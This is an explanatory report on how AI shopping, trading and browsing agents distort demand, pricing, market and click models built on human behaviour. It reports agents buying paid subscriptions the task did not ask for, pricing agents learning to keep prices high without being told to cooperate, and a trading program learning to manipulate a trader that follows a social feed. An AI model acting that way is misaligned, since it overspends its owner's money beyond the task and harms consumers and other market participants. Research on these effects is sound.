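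One task asked the agents to enter any contest on the site. The only contest came with a paid newspaper subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought one in all ten runs and Gemini in seven, using fictitious card details given in the prompt. The publisher would have recorded 27 new subscribers, although the task had not asked for a newspaper. The agents' choice of plan was just as uninformative about readers. Claude took the cheapest plan in 24 of its 30 subscriptions, and Gemini took the most expensive digital plan in 20 of its 27.

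With only ten runs per condition, an agent that never clicked a banner could still have a true click rate as high as about 26%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer agents may well scroll further and read images better, so the findings about which formats the agents missed are the least likely to last. The dependence on a page's code is more likely to last wherever agents read code instead of images. How such clicks affect real campaign budgets is a separate question about ad auctions.

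### When the AI ranks and the person chooses

Most shoppers who consult an assistant still buy for themselves. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, model this in two stages. A retailer decides which products to offer, an AI picks a shortlist from them, and the customer buys something from the shortlist or nothing at all. A product's sales then depend on

P(purchase of j) = the sum, over shortlists C containing j, of P(the AI shows C) × P(the customer picks j from C).

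Ordinary demand models contain only the last factor, with C equal to everything on the shelf.

They modelled the AI's part with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each product a positive weight. The chance that a product comes first is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The same rule then picks the second product from those left, and so on. To estimate the weights, they had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce 32,400 rankings, each listing the best five of ten real phone chargers, robot vacuums or pet leashes. The prompts described the shopper as short of money, looking for value or wanting the best.

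Agents' choices are regular enough to model. The fitted weights predicted the AI's first choice in 78.8% of 5,400 rankings from product sets held out of the fitting, compared with 10% for random guessing. The model typically assigned the exact ranking a probability of about 3.6%, compared with one in 30,240 for a random guess.

El Housni and Ibn Brahim combined these weights with invented customers to compare a retailer that allows for the AI with one that ignores it. Ignoring the AI reduced revenue by 2.5% to 11.4% on average, depending on how many products the retailer could stock and how many the AI would show, and by 57% in the worst case. The retailer that ignored the AI stocked 1.5 to 4.2 products too many on average. An extra product is harmless when customers see everything, but on a shortlist it can take the place of one that earns more.

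A retailer that ignored the AI lost 5.8% to 24.1% of revenue when the AI's taste did not match the customers' at all, and 0.6% to 5.7% when it matched fully. A retailer that knew only the AI's usual order of preference, and treated it as fixed, lost at most 0.53% on average. The AI's rankings were measured, but the revenue losses were calculated for an assumed population of synthetic customers.

The model also takes the customer's preferences as given, however the assistant presents the shortlist. This may make its forecasts of human choices less accurate. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had 2,012 people choose real eBooks, some with a search page and some with an AI assistant. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose sponsored books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when a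 search page merely placed them. The persuasion did not significantly reduce how often people kept their book when offered a dollar instead, so it didn't obviously leave them with books they disliked, but it did change both factors in the formula.

### A price set for people

An agent's choices also depend on what its owner tells it. In the mock shop, telling the agent to ignore position and that the user was price sensitive made the price coefficient three to six times as large. For GPT-4.1, it went from −1.59 to −9.24. The example below uses −9.24 for the agents, and its other numbers are invented.

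Suppose 100 shoppers want running shoes. A shop sells a pair for $100 that costs it $60, and 20 of the shoppers buy it while the other 80 buy a rival's. From years of data on human shoppers, the shop has estimated a price coefficient of −2. If it multiplies the price by x, the odds of a sale change from 20/80, or 0.25, to 0.25 × x^−2, and the expected share of buyers is 0.25 / (x² + 0.25). At $138, the expected share is 11.6% and the expected profit is 11.6 × $78, or $905, compared with $800 today. The shop's software recommends $138 because that price gives the highest expected profit.

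If 20 of the 100 shoppers send the same agent, with instructions to watch the price, the agents also buy the pair 20% of the time at $100. The shop's records then fit its model perfectly, and the shop can't see the difference in them. But multiplying the price by x multiplies the agents' odds of buying by x^−9.24, so at $138 only 1.3% of them buy.

| Price | People who buy | Agents that buy | Profit forecast from people only | Profit with 20% agents |
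|---|---|---|---|---|
| $93 | 22.4% | 32.8% | $740 | $809 |
| $100 | 20.0% | 20.0% | $800 | $800 |
| $110 | 17.1% | 9.4% | $856 | $779 |
| $138 | 11.6% | 1.3% | $905 | $744 |

The recommended price increase lowers profit by $56, whereas the shop expected a gain of $105. With agents in the market, the best price is about $93, which is below the current price. A price of $138 isn't extreme for the estimates, because the researchers often made random price changes that large.

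Without the instruction to watch the price, the error almost disappears. With its default coefficient of −1.59, GPT-4.1 is a little less sensitive to price than the people in this example, and the shop would make $928 at $138, slightly more than forecast. So the shop needs to know which model the agents use and also what their owners tell them, which it never sees. It could measure each group's price sensitivity by varying the price slightly, provided it can tell people and agents apart.

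### Pretend money, prompts and human habits

Nobody paid for anything in any of these experiments. This matters less for language models than for people, who choose differently when the money is real, because a model has no money of its own in either setting. Outside the laboratory, an agent has different information and supervision. It may know its owner's past purchases, and it may have to ask before it pays, as Operator did at each sensitive step in the newspaper study. If the owner rejects a strange choice, that choice never appears in the sales data. Tests with real goods are possible. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, separate Claude agents negotiated for each of them, and the volunteers exchanged the actual goods.

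Prompts are a more serious difficulty because the experimenters wrote them. Most mock-shop trials described a shopper with no preferences, but few real owners are like that. The price instruction eliminated the effect of the Overall Pick badge for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so a badge premium measured without it may be a poor guide to thrifty customers. Telling the agents to ignore position, however, left most of its effect in place. According to *Ads for Agents* (2026), the penalty for a sponsored label weakens when the agent's instructions name a booking platform as the party it serves. A shop's assistant and a customer's assistant could therefore respond differently to the same ad even if both ran on the same model.

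There is also a case for applying the human model to agents unchanged, since they learned from human writing and favour cheap, well-reviewed and recommended goods much as people do. The human model is a useful starting point, particularly for a shop with too few agent orders to fit another. But the similarity is not enough to predict what individuals will do. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions in which the best language model, given only a prompt, predicted the user's next action 11.86% of the time, and the models tended to buy more than the users had. A shop that relies on the similarity can also set the wrong price. In the shoe example, people and agents both preferred the cheaper pair, but the shop lost money by assuming that they preferred it equally strongly.

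## Simulated markets with AI traders

Prices in a financial market come from the traders' own orders, so a model fitted to human trading has to capture how traders react to one another. Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that trading records don't show which traders use which algorithms. Researchers therefore build small simulated markets and fill them with AI traders.

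### A share worth 14

In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had people trade a share whose value anyone could work out. Prices rose well above that value and then crashed, and later experimenters have seen the same pattern many times.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a market with 30 trading periods. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, the same as the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share is worth 14 throughout. A trader who pays 20 is betting that someone else will pay more.

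The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six language models, using 20 copies of one model per market. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market with fourteen models, again using 20 copies at a time, for 20 periods after three practice periods. Both studies measured the mean squared difference between the price and 14. For the models whose results each study singles out, the table gives the square root of this measure, which is a typical gap in units of cash.

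| Traders | Study | Typical gap from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People (average price over 19 markets) | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ouyang and Sui | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | Henning and colleagues | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Henning and colleagues | 1.8 |
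| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Ouyang and Sui | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |

The two papers reach opposite conclusions. Henning and colleagues write that language models mostly trade near the true value and should not stand in for people in such experiments. Ouyang and Sui report that the average price climbs above 14 and falls back, as it does when people trade, and they recommend using AI markets to study bubbles.

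Differences between models explain much of the conflict. In both studies, some models produce bubbles and others don't. Ouyang and Sui average over all their models, so a few bubble-prone ones can raise the whole average curve. Henning and colleagues' conclusion rests mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, although they classed their GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral markets as human-like. The two papers also compare prices with different benchmarks. A gap of 10 is a severe bubble relative to a value of 14, but it is half the gap that people produced. The shorter market may also have limited the bubbles.

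Instructions could account for some of the remaining difference. Bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui wrote prompts to suppress particular biases and grew when they wrote prompts to strengthen them. Updates to the language model matter at least as much. The typical gap fell from 10.7 with Llama 3.1 to 0.2 with Llama 3.3, so a model fitted to the older version's trades would have wrongly predicted a bubble for the newer one.

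### Which human habits carry over

Ouyang and Sui's agents expected recent price changes to continue. A 10% rise in the latest period raised an agent's forecast of the current period's return by about 1.2 percentage points and its forecast of the return over the following ten periods by about 6 points. The agents also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, a well-known habit of human investors. When bids outnumbered offers, the price usually rose in the next period, as it had in the 1988 experiments.

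Unlike people, the agents traded heavily on their forecasts. People's stated expectations only weakly predict their trades, perhaps because trading takes effort and attention. A model fitted to predict human investors' trades from their survey answers would have predicted much smaller orders than the agents placed.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, removed trading altogether. Six forecasters predict the next price for 50 rounds, and the price depends on their average forecast, f. There are two versions:

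price = 20/21 × (f + 3) + noise, and price = 20/21 × (123 − f) + noise.

Both markets have an equilibrium at 60. The feedback is self-fulfilling in the first (with a multiplier of about +0.95), as in a speculative market, and self-negating in the second (about −0.95), as when farmers who expect high prices plant too much and push prices down.

If every forecaster repeated the last price, the distance from 60 would shrink by about 5% a round in both versions and take 14 rounds to halve. People forecast differently, since their prices settle quickly in the self-negating version and slowly, if at all, in the self-fulfilling one. Groups of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents reproduced this difference between the versions as long as they could recall their reasoning from at least three rounds and the randomness setting was high. But the agents' forecasting strategies varied less than people's.

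The three studies therefore agree more than their abstracts suggest. Some models can reproduce the average shape of a human market, but individual AI traders tend to differ too little from one another. Henning and colleagues also found that trading strategies varied less among models than among people.

### Acting alike without copying

Lack of variety differs from herding, which means following other people's choices against one's own information. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, Federal Reserve experimenters found that language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Such agents can still all sell on the same day because they draw the same conclusion from the same news. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to agents trading in a live market.

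*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measures how similarly language models trade. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers compared the part of each model's trading that did not push the price back towards the asset's value. This part was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

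This weakens the earlier assumption that agents resemble only other agents from the same provider. If capable models from different companies also err together, ρ is higher than market shares alone imply. In the share experiment, newer versions of Llama and Gemini priced the share better than older ones, but its value could be calculated with simple arithmetic. The value of real shares can't be, and in real markets a better model may make smaller errors that more traders make at the same time.

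### Wealth managers that sell together

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The market contains 20 large American companies, with returns drawn from daily records for 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades then move the prices. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models.

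Each agent's opinion of a share has three ingredients. Kohli assumes that 40% of its variance is particular to the client. Of the remaining 60%, 48% is common to all AI models and 52% is common only to models from one provider. The chance that two random clients have the same provider is 0.66, based on one company's 80.5% share of chatbot use. The correlation between two agents' opinions is then

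ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

The variance formula for correlated customers implies that millions of clients then hold only about 1/ρ independent opinions, the same number as two independent investors. Splitting the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because all clients would still share 0.6 × 0.48 of the variance.

The concentration of opinions, equivalent to having only two independent investors, barely affected market-wide selling in the simulation. An agent that dislikes one share mostly sells it to buy another, so common opinions lead agents to buy the same shares without taking money out of the market. The market-wide falls came from protective rules that ran at the same time. Half of the agents cut their clients' holdings when volatility passed a target. After a bad day, these agents all calculated higher volatility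 from the same prices and sold at once, which pushed prices down and volatility up again. Another rule, which 30% of the agents used, halved a client's holdings after a loss of 15%.

Kohli measured the damage as the agents' own effect on the market in the worst 1% of five-day windows. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market's value, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Depending on the agents' share, it was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that held identical opinions but reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates. These ratios are rough estimates, with a value of 1.82 ± 0.79 at a 5% share.

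Annual volatility was 19.5% without the agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so their presence would hardly have changed the estimates of a risk model fitted to ordinary volatility.

| Remedy, with agents managing 5% of the market | Change in the worst 1% of five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | no measurable change |
| Random noise added to opinions | up to 12% worse |
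| Sales spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different settings for each client's protective rules | 52% smaller |
| A cap on agents' total trading after heavy days | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Spread sales, varied settings and a cap together | 63% smaller |

The combined remedy did not measurably harm clients, but noise made agents trade so much that clients lost up to 2.3% a year in welfare terms. The best remedy also depended on the rule. Varying the settings worked for rules based on volatility, because slower selling does not change the volatility that everyone observes. Slower selling worked better for rules based on losses. Kohli's simplified theory implied the reverse.

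Having many providers reduced the effect of an error at one of them. When Kohli fed false pessimistic news to the agents of a provider with 80% of clients, the market fell by 1.05%. When the same error occurred at one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19%.

The simulation's agent share and protective rules are assumptions, because nobody has large-scale data on trades by such agents. Making the rules' settings more varied can help only to the extent that real platforms use similar settings, and the simulation starts with them closely aligned. It also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales and cushion their effect on prices or sell first.

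### How independent programs learn to keep prices high

Kohli's agents never learn. Programs that do learn can end up charging more than they would in competition, without any instruction to cooperate. The standard example is Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit from taking that action in that situation, including later profits. After every round, the program moves the value in the cell it just used part of the way towards the profit it received plus the best value in the row for the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time passes.

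Suppose two shops sell the same shoe, and each shop's program chooses a high or a low price every round. Both shops earn 10 if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If only one shop charges the low price, it earns 13 and the other earns 3. Each program weights next round's profit at 90% of this round's. In a single round, a shop always earns more by charging the low price, because it gets 13 instead of 10 if the other shop's price is high and 6 instead of 3 if it is low.

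But each program's situation includes last round's prices, so its table can record what tends to follow a price cut. Suppose the tables have reached a state where both programs charge the high price after a round in which their prices matched, and the low price after a round in which they differed. A program that keeps its price high expects 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 in total. A program that cuts its price earns 13, then 6 while both charge the low price, and then 10 a round again:

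13 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 100 = 99.4.

Cutting the price loses a program slightly more than it gains. When a program tries a cut at random, the value it stores for the cut settles below the value for the high price, so it goes back to the high price. The programs reach this outcome without exchanging messages. They could just as well have settled on always charging the low price, worth 60 to each. Which outcome they reach depends on how they learn and what they happen to try.

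In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simulated pricing programs that used Q-learning learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They answered a price cut with a short price war, then gradually raised prices again.

High prices alone don't prove that programs are punishing one another for price cuts. A program might also charge too much because it stopped experimenting before it discovered that a cut would raise its profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both causes among simulated speculators with private information about a share. The speculators colluded by trading less aggressively than competitors would, which kept the price from revealing what they knew and left more profit for each. When random trading by others was light, they learned price triggers, punishing one another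 if the price moved past a threshold. When it was heavy, a few unlucky results led them to abandon aggressive trades permanently, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels, they did not collude.

The cause matters to rivals and regulators. A firm that undercuts programs with price triggers should expect retaliation, but it may win customers by undercutting programs that have learned badly. In both cases, the price reveals less of the speculators' information. A forecaster who learned from human trading how much news a price move reflects would therefore underestimate the news.

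Q-learners need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them to set prices. Language models come already trained and take instructions in plain language. Sara Fish and colleagues found that language-model pricing agents also reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses their study at length. Researchers have since studied how this happens. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examines what language models learn in markets from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets in which the competing models differ.

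### Speculators that exploit trend followers

A basic Q-learner only reacts to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also studied speculators that plan by predicting how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Their simulated market includes investors who buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall, and traders with limited money who bet against wrong prices.

An invented example shows how speculators can profit from trend followers. A share trades at 100, and two speculators privately learn that it is worth 105. Each share bought raises the price by 1, and each share sold lowers it by 1. The speculators buy five shares each, at an average of 105, which takes the price to 110. Trend followers buy one share for each unit that the price has risen, so they buy ten at an average of 115, and the price reaches 120. The speculators then sell their ten shares at an average of 115, making a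 profit of 100, and the price falls to 110. The trend followers react to the fall by selling their ten shares at an average of 105, and they lose 100. The price ends at 100, although the share is worth 105.

The trend followers' habit was stable in this example, so a model fitted to their past trades would have predicted their orders exactly. But the model would have been wrong about the market if it had treated the first rise, from 100 to 110, as ten units of good news. Only five units reflected news. The other five came from speculators, who could predict how the trend followers would respond and raised the price to lure them into buying.

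*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is at 120, each speculator wants to sell first, because in the example the first to sell five shares gets an average of 117.5 and the second gets 112.5. The plan therefore tends to break down when it is most profitable. Punishment is also weak before a bubble forms, because there is little profit to withhold from a speculator that abandons the plan. In the simulations, planning speculators nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more elaborate price trigger. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile.

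Economists knew before AI that speculators could profit by prompting trend followers to trade. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the idea to a model by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann and derives a similar result for learning agents. Dou, Goldstein and Ji add that programs can discover the strategy and coordinate on it by themselves. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a related simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader that followed the feed's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

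The planning model assumes that there are trend followers, but real ones may give up after losing money. People in the road game needed only a few days to adjust to predictable agents. Speculators could also target predictable machines. Spreading sales over five days worked in Kohli's simulation, but it would give speculators who plan ahead four days' notice of the remaining orders.

### People and AI traders in one market

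Goldstein argues that programs, unlike people, behave the same way inside and outside the laboratory because they cannot tell the difference. This holds for a Q-learner, which responds only to the rows of its table. But a Q-learner's strategy also depends on the other traders it learned against, and in these simulations the researchers invented those traders. Language models raise a further problem because their training data may include accounts of the 1988 experiment and its lessons, as Ouyang and Sui acknowledge.

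A realistic price curve is also weak evidence that the simulated traders resemble real ones. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) warns that a simulation can match aggregate patterns without matching a particular investor's decisions over time. Ouyang and Sui's average curve has the same shape as the human one, but it combines models whose prices stay close to 14 with models whose prices rise far above it.

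The simulations can still reveal assumptions that a market model takes from human data. They show that a mix of AI models can change the size of a bubble, that common selling rules can add risk that doesn't show up in ordinary volatility, and that predictable habits can attract traders who exploit them. They can't establish what share of traders would have to be AI agents for these effects to matter on a real exchange.

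Few researchers have run markets in which people and AI agents trade together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes one in which they bought shares in whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. The researchers held six sessions and also ran markets with only people and markets with only agents. They had trained the agent system beforehand for this task and aimed to improve forecasts of replication, so the results offer little evidence about bubbles. Goldstein and colleagues are working on a theory of trading between people and AI. In slides published by the ECB (2026), he reports that people may keep an advantage in many cases because they may have information that algorithms lack, although algorithms are better at learning from prices.

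The share worth 14 would suit such a test, with agents making up a quarter, half or three quarters of the traders, as in the road game. Ouyang and Sui's mixed markets suggest that mixing traders may or may not shrink bubbles. Pairing DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o mini produced much smaller bubbles than GPT-4o mini alone, but some other pairs did as badly as their more bubble-prone member. A few sensible agents might also run out of shares to sell, because Ouyang and Sui's market forbids selling borrowed shares. If five of 20 traders knew the right price, they would start with 20 of the 80 shares, and after selling those they could no longer hold the price down while the other fifteen kept bidding.

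## Click and recommendation models trained on automated activity

Sites rank products or songs by users' clicks and plays. Click models first correct the clicks for each item's position, but the correction depends on an assumption about how users read a page.

### How a click model separates "seen" from "relevant"

In the position-based model, a user clicks an item only after looking at it and judging it relevant:

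P(click on item i at rank k) = p_k × r_i.

Here p_k is the chance that a user looks at rank k, and r_i is the chance that a user who looks finds the item relevant. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses a form in which looking depends only on the rank. Engineers divide each item's click rate by p_k to recover its relevance. If users look at rank 10 one time in ten, a click there counts as ten clicks. The estimate is right on average if the model is true and users look at each rank at least some of the time.

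Engineers also have to learn p_k, which they can do only if items appear at different ranks. In an example from *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022), a site lists four items in the order A, B, C, D and gets click rates of 0.90, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.05. Listing them as B, A, D, C gives 0.80, 0.72, 0.20 and 0.10. If everyone looks at rank 1, the relevance of A is 0.90 and that of B is 0.80, and users look at rank 2 80% of the time. But C and D swap only with each other. C is twice as relevant as D, but its relevance could be anything from 0.40 to 1, so engineers can't tell whether it belongs at the top. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) gives the general condition that such swaps must link all the ranks and items into one connected network.

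### What agents do to the correction

Suppose people look at rank k with probability p_k and click item i, once they see it, with probability r_i. If AI agents make a share α of the visits and open item i with probability a_i at any rank, the click rate becomes (1 − α) × p_k × r_i + α × a_i. If agents like the same items as people, so that a_i is proportional to r_i, the click rate is still the product of a rank term and an item term. The model then overestimates how far down the page people read, but still ranks the items correctly. If a_i is not proportional to r_i, the click rate can't be factored this way.

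In a hypothetical example, an agent opens every result on a page to compare them. Everyone looks at item 1, at rank 1, and 30% of them find it relevant. One person in ten looks at item 10, at rank 10, and only 2% of those who look find it relevant. The site still uses the probabilities of looking at each rank, p_k, that it learned from people.

| Agents' share of visits | Estimated relevance of item 1 | Estimated relevance of item 10 |
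|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 0.35% | 30% | 5% |
| 1% | 31% | 12% |
| 3% | 32% | 32% |
| 5% | 34% | 52% |

An agent share of 0.35%, roughly Packer's figure when other bots are excluded, more than doubles the estimate for item 10 but doesn't change the order of the two items. At about 3%, the estimates no longer distinguish them. The errors are largest at the bottom of the list because the model multiplies every click there by ten. Re-estimating p_k from the mixed traffic would reduce the multiplier, but the model would then give too little weight to people's clicks on low-ranked items.

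Whether real agents read the whole list depends on how they receive it. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models pick four titles from a list of 48 unfamiliar songs. Most models chose about equally often from every part of the list, whereas people in an earlier experiment strongly favoured the top. However, Besbes and colleagues found large order effects in their mock shop, even in a text list of eight products.

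Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, varied how agents got their information. Ten models answered questions about invented people and places using a small search engine. The first results page held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document, and an agent could make only three calls in total, including both searches and page openings. Putting the misleading document ahead of the correct one raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers supplied all the evidence as full text, they detected no order effect in nine of the ten. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differed in difficulty, but it suggests that p_k for an agent depends on how easily it can open pages, which a shop changes whenever it redesigns its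 site or offers agents a direct feed.

An agent may also click on a document without approving of it. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer after doing so. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. The position-based model would count every one of those clicks as evidence in favour of the correct document.

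### Popularity counts

Many sites show how often others have bought or played an item. Hashemi and colleagues based their test on a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unknown songs, and some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. The AI agents took turns, read the lyrics of the songs they had picked and decided which to recommend. When they could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, their recommendations shifted away from those the same model made without the counts. By a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, this shift was about nine times as large as the one among people. It was about four times as large when the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

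People partly corrected the lucky leads that some songs gained early. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, later choices matched independent taste better than earlier ones did. When agents chose from a list ordered by popularity, the average change was close to zero. A site that relies on later visitors to correct lucky starts would lose some of that correction as agents replaced people. The human comparison is loose, since people listened to the songs and agents read them. More capable models also followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was ordered by popularity.

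### A click model trained on Moltbook

The most direct test of a click model on agents' activity comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer et al., 2026) uses 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, about half of everything on it. On human forums, a rule of thumb is that 90% of members only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. On Moltbook, 39% of the agents had posted at most once, 41% two to five times, 14% six to twenty times and 7% more often. About 28% posted in more than one community, compared with 7.5% of people on human platforms. The difference in how many members post is probably overstated. The human rule counts members who never post, but the Moltbook data seem to leave out most such agents, since the site claimed 1.5 million accounts at the time.

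The researchers scored each agent on five account and reputation signals:

- a verified email address
- a confirmed link to an owner
- karma, a score based on other agents' votes
- the ratio of followers to accounts followed
- the ratio of comments to posts

The top 40% of agents were labelled "high-validation" and the bottom 40% "low-validation", and a position-based model was trained on upvotes as low-validation agents replaced high-validation ones. AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586 by the time low-validation agents supplied half of the training data. Chance is 0.5, so the model lost nearly two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

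The study replaces one group of agents with another, so it doesn't measure how much a model of human clicks would suffer if agents joined the site. About half of the low-validation agents took part only once, against 18% of the others, and throwaway accounts would probably damage a click model on a human site too. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes are noisier than search clicks. They don't explain how they assigned a position to each upvote, and nobody can check the "seen" half of the model because Moltbook keeps no record of what each agent saw.

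Some of the users may not have been AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes exposed credentials that let anyone take over any account and post from it. Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI or a person with a script. A researcher at the security company Tenable registered accounts and posted as a bot, using a tool that could also upvote random comments. These reports date from the same weeks as the data. They show that people could pose as agents and that at least one did, but not how many upvotes came from people.

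Li and colleagues' recommenders also did poorly at learning Moltbook members' individual tastes, and a lack of data probably wasn't the only cause. Among agents with at least 100 recorded actions, the method that learns a profile of each member found 0.2% of the forums they joined next, and a method based only on which forums tend to share members found 0.8%, though both rates are very low. Accuracy also stayed level when the researchers left a gap of up to four weeks between training and testing, whereas models of human taste usually become less accurate over time.

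### Does a recommender need to know who decided?

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that a single action can't reveal whether an agent chose it or was following orders. For any post an agent writes on its own, its owner could have privately instructed it to write exactly the same post at the same time, so an observer who can't see the instructions can't tell the two cases apart, however much data they collect on that post. They make an exception when an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could have typed an instruction, because it then probably acted on its own. A slow response is consistent with either case.

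The argument seems sound, but it also applies to people. Someone who buys a pair of shoes may be following a partner's instructions, and shops have managed without knowing this. Whether a recommender needs this information depends on what it has to predict.

Suppose shoe A stands first on the page and agents buy it in 60 of 100 visits. Their owners may have asked for it by name, or the agents may have taken the first suitable shoe. If the shop leaves the page alone, it can forecast next week's sales without knowing which, but the two explanations predict very different sales if it moves shoe A to second place. It can find out by swapping the first two shoes for a random half of visits, as it would to learn p_k for people. If agents still buy shoe A in 60 of 100 visits when it is second, its position didn't matter. The test measures how agents respond as a group, which is enough for a ranking,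 but not why any one agent bought the shoe.

This approach suits purchases because the shop can see whether the owner keeps the shoes or returns them. Sun argues that a person can delegate a purchase because its value lies in the result, while the value of a song or film lies in experiencing it. An upvote or a play has no later result to check, so if one owner tells 88 agents to upvote a post, the model counts 88 favourable opinions and nothing corrects the count. For these signals, the site's operators do need to know whether a person or an agent produced them.

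### Automated plays in music streaming

Music services have faced this problem for years because fake plays earn money. Many services pay artists according to their share of all plays, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains, so someone who uploads a track and has bots play it takes money from other artists. These bots only need to play tracks, and nothing suggests that many of them are AI agents.

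The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detail. According to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), 8% of all streams on the service in 2025 were fraudulent, as were up to 85% of streams of tracks made entirely by AI. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of all streams, so their fraudulent streams would make up at most about 2.6% of the total. If the 1% to 3% range also held in 2025, at least two thirds of fraudulent streams were of other music.

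Fake plays distort the counts far more for AI-made tracks. If 85% of a track's plays are fake, its play count overstates its audience almost sevenfold. For the rest of the catalogue, the average overstatement is 6% to 8%. A recommender trained on raw play counts would rank the average human-made song about correctly but greatly overrate the tracks that bots promote.

Deezer removes streams it judges fraudulent from royalty payments, whatever the track, and keeps AI-made tracks out of its recommendations. According to Wendel (2026), in the Deezer announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, it had removed more than 42 million such tracks by August 2026. The recommendation filter doesn't take into account who played a track. Deezer doesn't say whether it also drops fake plays from the data that train its recommender. If it keeps them, bots that play a human-made song could still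 push it towards real listeners.

The 1% to 3% share is also partly a result of the filter, as Deezer says, so it is a poor measure of how much AI-made music people would otherwise hear. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI-made track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, but some of these listeners presumably liked what they had saved, and the filter takes no account of their taste or of the bots' plays. Deezer, which sells its audio detector to other companies, says the detector misses about two in 1,000 AI-made tracks. Deezer gives no error rate for detecting fake plays, so the 8% covers only the fake plays it caught.

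### Keeping agents' clicks apart

No company appears to have described a live recommender that learns from people and from AI agents separately. Abdollahpouri and colleagues treat building a system that serves both as a research problem. They suggest judging recommendations to agents by whether the chosen item met the user's stated goals, and recording how often the user overrode the agent.

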